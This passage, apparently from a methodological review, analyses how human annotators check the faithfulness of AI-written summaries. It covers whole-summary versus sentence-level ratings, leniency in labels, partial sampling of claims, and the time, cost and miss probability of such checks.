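The sentence-level figures involve no averaging within an answer. Agreement on correctness was still 0.88 when Bologna and colleagues counted a whole answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect.

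However, their measure of agreement, Randolph's kappa, assumes that each possible rating is equally likely by chance, so it doesn't correct for one answer being much more common than the others. The physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct. If each had marked 97% of sentences correct at random, kappa would still have been about 0.91. The figure of 0.90 may therefore show little more than that most of the sentences were plainly right.

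The low agreement on relevance is easier to interpret, because a sentence can be irrelevant by itself but necessary to the answer as a whole. Some of the physicians said they found it hard to judge sentences that depended on context, and splitting a summary removes some of that context. Small units suit questions that can be answered from a single passage, which includes most questions about faithfulness.

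Unlike in the earlier experiment, the rating method changed the ranking. In whole-answer ratings, the physicians' answers scored lowest for correctness (0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama). In sentence-by-sentence ratings, they scored highest (0.99, against 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama). The physicians wrote the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters confused saying more with being right. The preference for longer summaries that Liu and colleagues found supports this explanation. Alternatively, people reading whole answers may have marked them down for leaving out something important, which checking individual sentences would not detect.

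At the end of the study, however, the physicians rated six answers again and repeated their own correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. Splitting may make different people agree more without making each person more consistent, but six answers are too few to be sure.

### Whether people tolerate errors in a whole summary

A label on a whole summary can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues suspected in *Averaging Bias* that people fall back on a general impression because checking every sentence is so demanding. They tested whether human labels follow the mean of a model's sentence verdicts or the minimum, as the all-or-nothing rule requires.

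If the model is always right and people apply the strict rule, the human labels will match the minimum exactly and the mean less well. So if the labels match the mean better, that is evidence that people are being lenient, provided the model makes few enough mistakes.

The table shows the results for the four collections of labelled texts. The correlations are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models overall. The last column gives the results of a manual check of sentences from summaries labelled faithful that all five models had classified as unfaithful.

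| Collection | Average sentences | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Models favouring the mean | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

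The difference between the correlations is clearly larger than the margin of error only in HaluEval. The evidence is weakest for DiverSumm, which is the most relevant dataset here because its summaries are the longest. The minimum had the higher correlation there for two of the models, by about 0.05 each. This doesn't show that people were strict with long summaries, because the gap can be small or absent even when people are often lenient. When Zhang and colleagues simulated DiverSumm with 40% of the labels following a lenient majority rule, the two correlations were equal.

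The two collections with the most consistent results are also poor tests of human leniency. Nobody judged the HaluEval summaries as wholes. HaluEval took existing news summaries, assumed they were faithful, and had ChatGPT write false versions. An error in a "faithful" HaluEval summary is therefore an error in the original news summary, and many of the errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed were leftover website text.

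AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions and other texts that aren't summaries. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 25 by hand, and only 4% contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences, whereas the models rated 47% of the collection as mixed in this way. The minimum and the mean can differ only on mixed texts. For two of the five models, the human labels matched the maximum better than the mean. Nobody would propose the maximum as a rule, because it passes a whole text if just one sentence is faithful. Errors by the models may explain much of the result for this collection.

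Some labels in the other two collections also came from detailed annotation. In one part of AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual wrong words, and a single mark was enough to label the whole summary unfaithful. If a summary with an error was still labeled faithful, averaging can't be the cause. The annotators either overlooked the error or thought it acceptable, and both can also happen in claim-by-claim rating.

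Relying on model judges adds further uncertainty. On AggreFact-CNN, the test can tolerate mistakes on up to 17.5% of sentences. The five models' estimated error rates ranged from 12% to 16%, but these estimates came from only 25 summaries. All five confidence intervals extend past the limit, with upper ends between 22% and 26%, although the paper describes the intervals as lying below it. The calculation also assumes that the models' mistakes are independent and equally likely on faithful and unfaithful sentences.

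The manual check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on comparing correlations. In one confirmed error, the summary of a football report says that the Foxes beat Arsenal and West Brom in successive matches, but the report supports only the win over West Brom. The researchers did the annotation themselves, without seeing the models' verdicts or the original labels. However, they labelled only the flagged sentences, so they could have worked out which ones the models had rejected. On DiverSumm, they could check only ten sentences from six summaries. They confirmed five, rejected two and could not decide on three.

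It is harder to say how common such errors are. All five models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful in 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 7% of those in DiverSumm. Some of these were false alarms, but requiring all five models to agree also leaves out errors that only some of them flagged. A few per cent seems a reasonable minimum for these two collections.

### The same leniency inside a sentence

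Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the same five models judged those claims. For every model, on both collections they used, the human labels matched the mean of the model's claim judgments better than the minimum. This is better evidence of leniency than the summary-level results, because people had labelled the same sentences that were being tested.

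All five models flagged at least one claim in 14% of the sentences that people had labelled faithful in one collection and 10% in the other. The researchers reviewed ten of these flagged sentences from each collection and confirmed an unsupported detail in four from the first and five from the second. If those cases are typical, about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an unsupported detail, though twenty cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

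The confirmed errors are small but could matter. One sentence gives the number of a council resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another says that a city will provide a 10.4-acre site for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. A person can easily approve such a sentence because the rest of it is right, so checking a summary sentence by sentence doesn't fully solve the problem. Splitting the housing sentence into claims would produce the claim that the city will provide the site, and the checker would have to decide whether that is settled.

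### Keeping the errors visible in the score

These results support asking people about small units, because a checker who has to answer yes or no about the win over Arsenal can't let it pass just because the other sentences are right. The usual score then averages the answers, which brings back the same leniency. But anyone who needs a stricter score can calculate one from the separate answers, which isn't possible with a single label on the whole summary.

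The average remains useful for comparisons. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) studied automatic checkers on four collections of long documents. They found that finely graded scores measured the checkers' abilities more reliably than labels of faithful or unfaithful. Unlike a two-way label, a graded score can distinguish a summary with one error from a summary with ten.

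When the aim is to clear a single summary, one false alarm is enough to fail it under the all-or-nothing rule. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of faithful claims, and these mistakes are independent, a perfectly faithful summary with 24 claims will pass only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴), although the average score would fall by just three points. Anyone who applies the all-or-nothing rule therefore needs to recheck each rejected claim before rejecting the summary. A good summary will have few rejected claims, and a second checker can start from the passages that the first one found.

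## Experiments that score only a sample of the claims

Rating a summary with 24 claims takes 72 answers if three annotators judge every claim. Two experiments tested whether rating only a sample of the claims would give nearly the same scores as rating all of them. Shapira and colleagues ran one on salience in 2019, and Krishna and colleagues later ran one on faithfulness.

### Crowd workers and 32 content units

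Shapira and colleagues tested their crowd-worker version of the Pyramid method on data from the 2005 and 2006 Document Understanding Conferences, which compared summarising systems on shared topics. Each topic had source documents, four reference summaries, and summaries by 22 or 25 systems. Every summary was 250 words long. Experts had already extracted an average of 105 content units per topic and checked the systems' summaries for each one.

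In the lightweight version, two crowd workers read each reference summary and each write eight short statements of fact from it. After removing duplicates and overlong statements, Shapira and colleagues had about 51 per topic, from which they sampled 32. Five workers then judged whether a system's summary supported each of the 32, and the majority answer counted:

score = (sampled units found in the summary) / 32

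The lightweight version doesn't merge and weight repeated facts as the expert method does, because crowd workers would find the merging difficult. A fact that appears in three reference summaries can therefore enter the pool three times, so it is more likely to be sampled and may count more than once. This gives repeated facts extra weight, roughly as the expert method's weights do.

Writing the units cost $4.80 per topic. Judging one system's summary of a topic cost $5.40, or about three cents per answer, which came to $108 for all 20 topics from 2006. Shapira and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for the expert method, so the size of the saving is unknown.

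They compared the systems' scores with those from the expert Pyramid method, and also compared an older set of experts' whole-summary ratings with the Pyramid scores. The table gives Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves, and Spearman correlations, which compare the rankings.

| Collection | Sampled units, Pearson | Whole-summary rating, Pearson | Sampled units, Spearman | Whole-summary rating, Spearman |
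|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (10 topics) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 2006 (20 topics) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The 2006 results are more informative because the 2005 systems were hard to tell apart by any method. Expert Pyramid scores separated the 2006 systems into eight clearly different groups, but the 2005 systems into only two. In 2006, crowd workers who judged a sample of units came closer to the expert Pyramid ranking than experts who rated whole summaries.

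The scores were also fairly repeatable. New judgements for eight of the 2006 systems changed their scores by 10% on average. In an earlier study by Gillick and Liu, crowd workers' whole-summary ratings changed by 24% in a similar test.

A correlation of 0.74 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement with the expert method. It is unclear how much of that comes from sampling, because the lightweight version also replaced experts with crowd workers and used a different set of units without explicit weights. To test sample size separately, Shapira and colleagues repeatedly discarded some of their data at random and recalculated the correlations. Using fewer units lowered the correlation, though it had roughly levelled off by 32 units. Cutting the workers per unit from five to three lowered it by 0.06 to 0.08. The correlation rose as topics were added and was still rising at 20, the most they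 had.

So for comparing systems, extra money was probably better spent on another topic than on a 33rd unit. Scores on individual topics were less reliable, because the 32 units sometimes missed important information and systems that had included it unfairly lost credit. Shapira and colleagues suggest adjusting the sample size to the complexity of the topic.

### Resampling the LongEval answers

Krishna and colleagues tested sampling for faithfulness using answers they already had from three annotators on every unit of their story and biomedical summaries. For each annotator, they drew a separate random sample containing a fraction f of a summary's units, then recalculated the scores from those samples. They tried values of f from 0.1 to 0.9 and used 1,000 random subsets to calculate the uncertainty.

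With half the units scored (f = 0.5), the 95% interval for Kendall's tau between the partial and full scores was 0.78 to 0.89 across the random subsets. The paper's abstract gives only the upper figure. A real project draws one sample, so its tau could fall anywhere in that range. About one pair of summaries in 18 changes order at a tau of 0.89, compared with one in nine at 0.78.

The standard deviation across annotators rose by 30 to 40% at f = 0.5. For stories, that increase would take it from 6.8 points to about 9, still about half the 18.5 points for whole-summary ratings. Claim-by-claim rating had a smaller spread than whole-summary rating at every value of f for stories, but a larger one for biomedical papers once f fell to 0.3 or below.

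Averaging over fewer answers explains most of this. If disagreements are independent, the spread grows in proportion to 1/√f, so it rises by 41% at f = 0.5 and by 83% at f = 0.3. An 83% rise would take the ordinary biomedical summaries from 7.3 points to about 13, compared with 11.8 for whole-summary ratings. The biomedical summaries with copying blocked started at 9.3 points, so even a rise of 30 to 40% would take them to 12 or 13, slightly above the 11.7 for whole-summary ratings. The gain in agreement may therefore disappear at f = 0.5 for technical summaries that reword their source, as modern systems usually do.

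Under partial annotation, though, a larger spread doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. Suppose a summary has 24 claims, four of them false, and two annotators who would agree on every claim each score a different half. If one half contains one false claim and the other contains three, the annotators' scores are 92 and 75. Giving both the same half would remove this difference, but then neither would see the other 12 claims. Some of the extra spread comes from using different samples, which cover more of the summary and had given more accurate scores in the early trials.

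### How much of the summary three half-samples cover

The "half" in the headline result describes one annotator's work. Two short calculations, neither of them in the paper, show how much that matters.

The first concerns coverage. If three people each judge an independent random half, the chance that all three skip a given claim is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Together they see

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the claims

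If three people each judge a random half of a summary's 24 claims, together they cover 21 of the claims on average, whereas one person judging half would cover only 12. The three people give 36 answers in total. One person could cover every claim with 24 answers, but nobody would check that person's judgement.

Coverage is also uneven when three people each score a random half of the claims. On average, three of the 24 claims get answers from all three people, nine from two, nine from one and three from nobody. Only the first three claims allow a majority vote among three people. If coverage matters most, two people can split the 24 claims between them and cover them all with 24 answers, but no claim gets a second opinion.

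### How high tau would be by chance

The second calculation concerns the comparison itself. The sampled answers are part of the full set, so the two scores are bound to be correlated. Suppose every summary had the same underlying error rate, so that full scores differed only by luck. One annotator's half-sample would share half of that luck. For a sampling fraction f, the correlation r between the partial and full scores would be

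r = √f

If scores are roughly normally distributed, Kendall's tau follows from the correlation:

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

At f = 0.5, r is 0.71 and tau is 0.5, even though there are no real differences between summaries to detect. Averaging three annotators with independent samples raises the correlation, because their samples together contain more of the claims. If the annotators give the same answer whenever they judge the same claim, it becomes

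r = √(3f / (1 + 2f))

This gives a tau of about 0.67 at f = 0.5. If the annotators disagree on some claims, tau is between 0.5 and 0.67. The table shows both calculations for other sampling fractions.

| Sampling fraction (f) | Claims seen by at least one of three people | Labour, in full passes | Chance tau, one person | Chance tau, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
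| 0.3 | 66% | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 97% | 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 2.7 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The column that applies depends on whether Krishna and colleagues averaged the three annotators' scores before calculating tau. They do not report this, and the documentation for their software lists scripts for two of the other analyses but none for this one. They probably averaged the scores, because if they had calculated tau separately for each annotator, different samples could hardly have been more accurate than a shared one. Each annotator would have had a random half of the claims either way.

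If so, the reported 0.78 to 0.89 should be compared with about 0.67 rather than zero. The reported values are clearly higher, so the half-samples did pick up real differences between summaries. Those differences were large because the collection mixed human-written summaries with the output of much weaker models. Summaries closer in quality would be harder to rank, and tau would fall towards the chance figure, which fits Krishna and colleagues' warning about summaries with very few errors.

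By the same reasoning, if scores averaged over three half-samples have a tau of 0.78 to 0.89, a lone checker's score from one half-sample would have a tau of roughly 0.65 to 0.81. This again assumes that scores are normally distributed and that annotators agree. At a tau of 0.65, more than one in six pairs of summaries would change order.

The overlap between the partial and full scores is reasonable when the goal is to predict a particular summary's full score from the half of the answers already known. It is misleading only when a reader takes a high tau as evidence that the ratings are accurate. Both scores use the same person's answers, so a false claim that an annotator wrongly accepted counts as faithful in both. New annotators would have answered some questions differently, since even the original three did not always agree.

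The test of the lightweight Pyramid was harder in this respect, because the experts had produced their scores independently. Its Pearson correlation of 0.74 in 2006 corresponds to a tau of only about 0.53 under the same normal approximation. This gap can't be used to measure the effect of the overlap, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. For example, Shapira and colleagues ranked whole systems, while Krishna and colleagues ranked individual summaries.

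### What resampling leaves untested

Krishna and colleagues had annotators judge every unit, then sampled the judgments by computer, so their experiment saved no annotation time. It tested whether sampling preserved the order of the scores, but did not measure how many errors annotators would have caught by judging only a sample.

People who judge only half the claims might also judge them differently. An annotator who judges every claim gets to know the story and the summary along the way, and the resampled answers benefit from that familiarity. Someone who sees 12 scattered claims knows the text less well and may overlook a connection between two of them, but is also less tired and may search more carefully. Resampling can't show which effect is stronger.

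The method is easy to adopt because the software that Krishna and colleagues released has a setting for the fraction of units to annotate. The example in its documentation sets this to half. But no later study seems to have given new annotators a random sample of a summary's claims and compared their results with a full annotation. Later projects have either used samples without testing them or gone back to judging every claim.

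*LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) used the smallest samples, three sentences from each AI-written summary of a scientific paper. Summaries in its two collections average nine or eleven sentences. Three people with scientific or medical training judged the same three sentences. Their agreement on single sentences, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76 for summaries of biomedical papers and 0.54 for the other collection, which was mostly physics papers.

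These figures measure agreement only on the sampled sentences; nobody read the other six or eight. With three sentences per summary, one person's score for a summary can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100. Bishop and colleagues also sampled the source, showing annotators only the two passages that a program had found most similar to each sentence. This probably made it easier to agree, but a sentence whose support was elsewhere in the paper would count as unfaithful.

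In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues sampled 40 sentences from each of the long AI-written research reports they studied, which can contain hundreds of claims. Specialists checked these sentences against the wider scientific literature. The researchers favoured important and risky claims, so the share of errors in the sample doesn't estimate the share in the whole report. They did not compare the sample with a full check, which would have been very expensive because checking a single claim can take hours.

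Other projects used every unit. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) adapted the lightweight Pyramid to news articles but showed its crowd workers the full set of units. Each article had one reference summary instead of four, so sampling would have saved less work. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), each of three annotators labelled all 1,952 claims taken from AI-written answers.

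Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, also kept the full set of units, but halved the human work differently, by replacing half of the human-written units with ones that a program had extracted. They then used a model to check the systems' summaries for all the units. Choosing the half at random gave unstable results, sometimes worse than using only the program's units. They then trained a second program to predict which sentences would be hard to split automatically, and kept the human-written units for those. On two collections, this lowered the correlation with human scores for individual summaries by only 0.01. Unlike partial annotation, which leaves the unsampled claims unjudged, this method still covered the other half of the content with the program's units. Even so, the result suggests that the choice of which half people work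 on can matter.

### Fewer claims or fewer summaries

A project that can't afford to judge everything can also fully check a smaller set of summaries. For *QAPyramid*, Zhang and colleagues had units for 500 news articles but only enough money to evaluate systems on 50 of them. They judged every unit for those 50, which produced 8,910 judgements, each made by three people.

For a system estimate, spreading the same number of answers over more summaries is usually more precise, because claims from one summary tend to resemble one another in quality. If a checker judges k randomly chosen claims in each of m summaries, the standard error of the system's average score is approximately

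standard error = √((variance between summaries + variance of a single claim / k) / m)

Suppose that 20% of a system's claims are false on average, and that the underlying error rate varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 10 points. Judging all 24 claims in each of 10 summaries takes 240 judgments and gives a standard error of about 4.0 points. Judging 12 claims in each of 20 summaries takes the same number of judgments but lowers the standard error to about 3.4 points.

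This agrees with the lightweight Pyramid results, where adding topics kept helping after the benefit of adding units had levelled off. But those workers only had to compare short texts. In faithfulness checking, ten more summaries may mean reading ten more sources of 5,000 words each, which could take far more work than checking 12 fewer claims per summary saves. If several systems have summarized the same sources, a checker can read each source once and sample claims from all its summaries.

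To test partial annotation directly, researchers could randomly assign new checkers to judge either all the claims in a summary or half of them. Some summaries would contain planted errors. The researchers would record the hours worked and the errors found, and compare both groups' scores with a full annotation by other people.

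## Records of the time and money that checking takes

Checking half the claims in a summary takes more than half the time, because a checker has to learn the source before judging any of them. For one checker and one summary, the time is roughly

T = R + m × c

where R is the time spent learning the source, m is the number of claims checked and c is the time per claim. Sampling lowers m but leaves R unchanged, so it saves little when R is large.

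R depends mostly on the length of the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians read simulated primary care records to summarize them. Reading a record took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds and ranged from under a minute and a half to 20 minutes. GPT-4 typically summarized a record in 16 seconds. To check one of GPT-4's summaries, a clinician would have to do most of the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

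### The first few claims take the longest

Krishna and colleagues timed annotators as they checked human-written story summaries. Half of the summaries contained a planted error, such as a swapped name or an added "not". For some summaries, the annotators saw the story without highlights. For others, the software highlighted the story passages that a program or the researchers had matched to each unit of the summary.

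| Highlighted passages | Median seconds per unit, all units | Median seconds per unit, first five | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 115.6 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Chosen by a program | 48.2 | 84.6 | 92% | 0.64 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 40.4 | 60.4 | 92% | 0.63 |

Annotators became much faster after about the first fifth of a summary, with or without highlights, because by then they knew the story. Without highlights, each of the first five units took almost three times as long as the overall median.

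The program's highlights saved 31 seconds on each early unit, but the overall median was 7 seconds longer with them. The program's top three suggestions included the right sentence only 61% of the time. If the highlights slowed each later unit by 7 seconds, the early gain would be gone after about 28 units. They would save a minute or two for someone judging 15 claims but no time for someone judging 30. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers' own highlights worked better, but somebody had to find those passages first, which is much of the work of checking.

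Annotators found highlights useful for confirming statements that closely followed the source's wording, but one wrote that for summaries with many errors the highlights "were often a mess". Almost all the annotators thought they had to read the whole source even with highlights. One had tried skimming but decided it was easier to read everything first.

Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $16.50 an hour, so a typical 41-second judgement cost about 18 cents. They also tried cheaper workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, but these workers classified only 62% of the units in the qualification test correctly, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Guessing would have given about 50%.

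### How much time a half-sample saves

Suppose that a summary of a 5,200-word story has 30 claims, and that the medians without highlights are typical times. Judging every claim then takes

5 × 115.6 + 25 × 41.4 = 1,613 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Judging 15 claims takes 992 seconds, or about 17 minutes, a time saving of 38%. If the checker also has to read the story separately, reading at about 240 words a minute adds 22 minutes in both cases and reduces the saving to 21%.

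| Claims judged | Judging time | Saving | Time including separate reading | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 min | – | 49 min | – |
| 20 | 20 min | 26% | 42 min | 14% |
| 15 | 17 min | 38% | 39 min | 21% |
| 10 | 13 min | 51% | 35 min | 28% |
| 5 | 10 min | 64% | 32 min | 35% |

The table gives two savings because the times for the first five units may already include some reading. Together those units take less than ten minutes, which is too short to read the whole story at an ordinary speed. But an annotator may still have read the whole story while the first unit was on the screen. That would produce one very long time and four ordinary ones, which would hardly change the median.

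For the same reason, the medians probably understate the total. A ten-minute search for a passage that doesn't exist adds ten minutes to the work but barely affects the median. If such searches are common, judging takes longer than the table shows, and sampling saves more time.

The savings also depend on how many people check the summary, because each of them has to learn the source. With separate reading, one person needs 49 minutes to judge all the claims, and two people who divide the claims need 77 minutes between them. Three people who each judge half the claims need about 116 minutes between them, 2.4 times as long as one person.

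Checking several summaries of the same story has the opposite effect, because one reading of the story is enough for all of them. With five summaries of 30 claims each, judging half the claims would cut the total time by 39%, from about 132 minutes to 80. This assumes that the slow start happens only once per story.

Krishna and colleagues suggested that people giving whole-summary ratings for biomedical papers spend 15 minutes reading each paper, 5 minutes on each of its three summaries, and 5 minutes reconsidering the scores, for a total of 35 minutes per paper. Judging 24 claims in each summary instead, at 41.4 seconds a claim, would take about 50 minutes. With the same 15 minutes of reading, the total would be about 65 minutes per paper, nearly twice as long.

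Claim-by-claim rating is worth the time if it adds enough precision. For the stories, one claim-by-claim rater gave about as much precision as seven whole-summary raters, so claim-by-claim rating was clearly the better use of time. For the biomedical summaries with copying blocked, one claim-by-claim rater matched fewer than two whole-summary raters, so the method may have had no advantage. This comparison is rough because the 35 minutes is a suggested time and the pace per claim comes from stories.

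### Checking summaries of whole books

For a book, R can exceed the budget of most projects. The books that Kim and colleagues used averaged about 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 90,000 words. A book of that length takes more than six hours to read at 240 words a minute.

Kim and colleagues avoided paying for reading time by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. They recruited 14 native English speakers through a freelancing site, asked which recent books they had read, and bought electronic copies of 26 of them. Nearly all had come out in 2023 or 2024, which made it less likely that the models' training data covered them.

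Five models summarized each book, and one annotator judged all the claims from that book's five summaries. Annotators could search the text of the book. They labeled each claim "faithful", "unfaithful", "partial support" or "can't verify", and were asked to give reasons and quote evidence where relevant. They supplied quotations for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims and written reasons for 1,513.

The project cost $5,200 for 130 summaries, or $200 per book, $40 per summary and about $1.65 per claim. Annotators averaged 5.4 minutes per claim and about 11 hours per book, with a standard deviation of more than six hours per book. Because the fee was fixed, an annotator who needed 17 hours for a book earned about $12 an hour, compared with $18 for one who took the average time. Paying annotators to read the books as well, at $18 an hour, would have added about $3,000.

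Under this arrangement, almost nobody could check the annotators' work. Kim and colleagues found second readers for only two of the books, who checked 115 claims, fewer than 4% of the total. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. The 8.7% on which they disagreed is slightly more than the 7.8% of all claims that annotators had labelled unfaithful. Single opinions may still be good enough to compare the best and worst models, whose shares of faithful claims differed by more than 20 percentage points, but they are weaker evidence that any particular claim is false.

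Kim and colleagues also tested whether each annotator labeled claims consistently. For five books, they compared the first and last summaries each annotator labeled and found 46 pairs of claims with the same meaning. The annotators had given both claims in every pair the same label. This makes careless answers unlikely, but a reader who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it both times.

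The quotations did less to make second opinions cheaper than they could have, because Kim and colleagues found that the passages often lacked the context a new checker would need to judge a claim without reading the book. Many passages referred to characters only by pronouns, and claims about a book's themes rested on the whole text. One annotator said of such broad claims, "I could recite the entire book."

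The summaries date from February 2024, and the models that wrote them, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind current ones. The cost of checking a claim should have changed less than the error rates, because checking a true claim takes much the same work whichever model wrote it. But each error costs more to find as errors become rarer. At $1.65 per claim, finding each unfaithful claim cost about $14 in Mixtral's summaries, where 11.5% of claims were unfaithful, and about $79 in Claude 3 Opus's, where 2.1% were. If one in 500 of a newer model's claims were unfaithful, finding each one would cost over $800.

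In an earlier project, *BOOOOKSCORE* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked confusing passages in summaries of books they had not been asked to read, and wrote a question about each passage. This took about 30 minutes and cost $15 per summary. The summaries could be up to 1,200 tokens long, about twice the average in Kim and colleagues' project, where checking each summary took more than two hours. Searching the book and recording evidence probably explain most of the extra time. The quicker method tests only whether a summary makes sense, so a clear and well-organised fabrication would pass.

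Chang and colleagues also asked annotators whether they agreed with problems that another person or a model had marked. This cost about 25 cents per problem. Confirming a suspected error in a faithfulness check would cost more, because the annotator also has to check the source, but it should still be much cheaper than searching for errors from scratch.

### Why the cost of a claim varies so much

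Later projects report times per claim from ten seconds to several minutes. The fastest rate is from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short AI-written answers to factual questions, where people judged about 350 claims an hour. The answers averaged 24.5 tokens, and a program split each into about five fragments at punctuation marks and common words such as "the". Each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Once a person had found the answer there, they could judge most of the fragments quickly.

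Even at this speed, judging all 34,145 claims would have taken about 100 hours. Dentan and colleagues had two language models do it instead, for about $50, and used people only to check samples.

The figure of about $7.50 per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026) is for a much larger task. Three people checked each claim from an AI-written answer against up to ten web pages, at $2.50 and about three minutes per person. Each annotator went through the pages in order and stopped when one settled the question. If none did, the annotator had to look through them all. The final verdict for 29% of claims was that no page settled them. Each judgement also included a rating of the claim's importance and, where a page settled it, a link and a quotation.

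Clinicians checking statements against hospital records worked at a similar pace. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a checker called *VeriFact* (unrelated to the fact-extraction project *VERIFACT*). To test it, they split doctor-written and AI-written accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement against the patient's notes. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement.

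One AI-written account in the paper contains 30 claims. At 2.4 minutes per claim, one clinician would need about 73 minutes to check it, and three clinicians would need more than three and a half hours in total. The median length of the AI-written accounts was just 164 words.

The table compares the records for a single person's judgement. Some of the figures are calculated from reported totals or hourly pay.

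| Project | What people checked | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | Fragments of short answers, against a Wikipedia page | 10 seconds | Not reported |
| Krishna and colleagues | Clauses of story summaries, yes or no | 41 seconds | $0.18 |
| Chung and colleagues | Statements about hospital stays, against patients' notes | 2.4 minutes | Not reported |
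| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | Claims from AI answers, against up to ten web pages | 3 minutes | $2.50 |
| Kim and colleagues | Claims from book summaries, with reasons and quotations | 5.4 minutes | $1.65 |

Checking took about 30 times as long in the slowest record as in the fastest, and the size of the source explains only part of the difference. Some of Kim and colleagues' annotators knew at once whether a claim was true but then struggled to find a quotation that proved it. A project that needs only verdicts could therefore work faster, but reviewing them later would be harder.

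Kim and colleagues' annotators, who read novels, spent longer on each claim than the fact-checkers did, but each judgement cost less. The annotators cost about $18 an hour, while the fact-checking project paid a professional annotation company a total of about $50 per hour worked. Anyone budgeting for a new project would do better to time a pilot on their own documents than to borrow a price per claim from another field.

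Having one person check each claim is cheapest, but the clinicians' answers suggest that it is least reliable for the claims that matter most. On claims from AI-written accounts, the clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time when at least one of them called the claim unsupported. Some fall is inevitable, because this group leaves out every claim that all three accepted. But when two of three people agree and the third differs, only one of the three possible pairs matches, which is 33% agreement, so usually one clinician was probably objecting alone. A single checker's verdict on such a claim would depend on which clinician read it.

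### Time in legal and clinical work

Preparing the claims can take as long as judging them. For *Gavel* (2026), trained annotators extracted facts from long summaries of legal cases for a 26-item checklist. They were paid $18 an hour and took about an hour per summary, without reading the case documents. The formula for T leaves this work out. Language models can now do much of it, but a person still has to compare the list with the summary to be sure it is complete.

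Skipping whole documents saves more time than skipping individual claims, because nobody has to learn the source. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tried this with AI-written answers to questions about contracts. A model split each answer into points and judged them, and lawyers reviewed only the answers that scored below a threshold. They estimate that this saved up to 50% of review time on their own contracts and up to 30% on a public collection.

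Those are the best cases. The researchers work for a legal AI company and Amazon Web Services, so they have an interest in the result. The estimates also leave out the cost of any errors in the answers the model cleared. This method is better suited to finding answers that need correction than to clearing the rest.

Everyday review is much quicker than any of the claim-by-claim checks of long documents. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of an orthopaedic office, found that physicians took an average of 55 seconds to edit an AI-written visit note and 81 seconds to write their own. They had presumably just seen the patient, so R was close to zero. But they were editing the note as a whole, in less than half the time that Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent on one statement. Editing the AI's note instead of writing one saved an average of 26 seconds, less than Krishna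 and colleagues' annotators typically needed to check a single clause.

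## The probability that a sample misses an error

A checker who judges only half of a summary's claims may not read the false one. The chance of this is easy to calculate if the checker chooses claims at random and recognises every false claim they read. People also overlook errors in claims they have read, so the figures below are best cases.

### Missing the false claims in one summary

Suppose that a summary has N claims, that k of them are false, and that the checker judges n. Write C(a, b) for the number of different sets of b items that someone can choose from a items. The checker then has C(N, n) possible samples. Only samples drawn entirely from the N − k true claims miss every error, and there are C(N − k, n) of those. All samples are equally likely, so

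P(missing every error) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

If one of 24 claims is false and the checker judges 12, the chance of missing the false claim is 12/24, or 50%. If two are false and the first is among the unchecked claims, 11 of the other 23 claims are also unchecked, so the chance of missing both is 12/24 × 11/23, or 24%. With a third false claim, the chance of missing all three is 12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22, or 11%.

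| False claims among 24 | Chance of missing all, 6 judged | 12 judged | 18 judged | Claims to judge for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 23 |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% | 19 |
| 3 | 40% | 11% | 1% | 15 |
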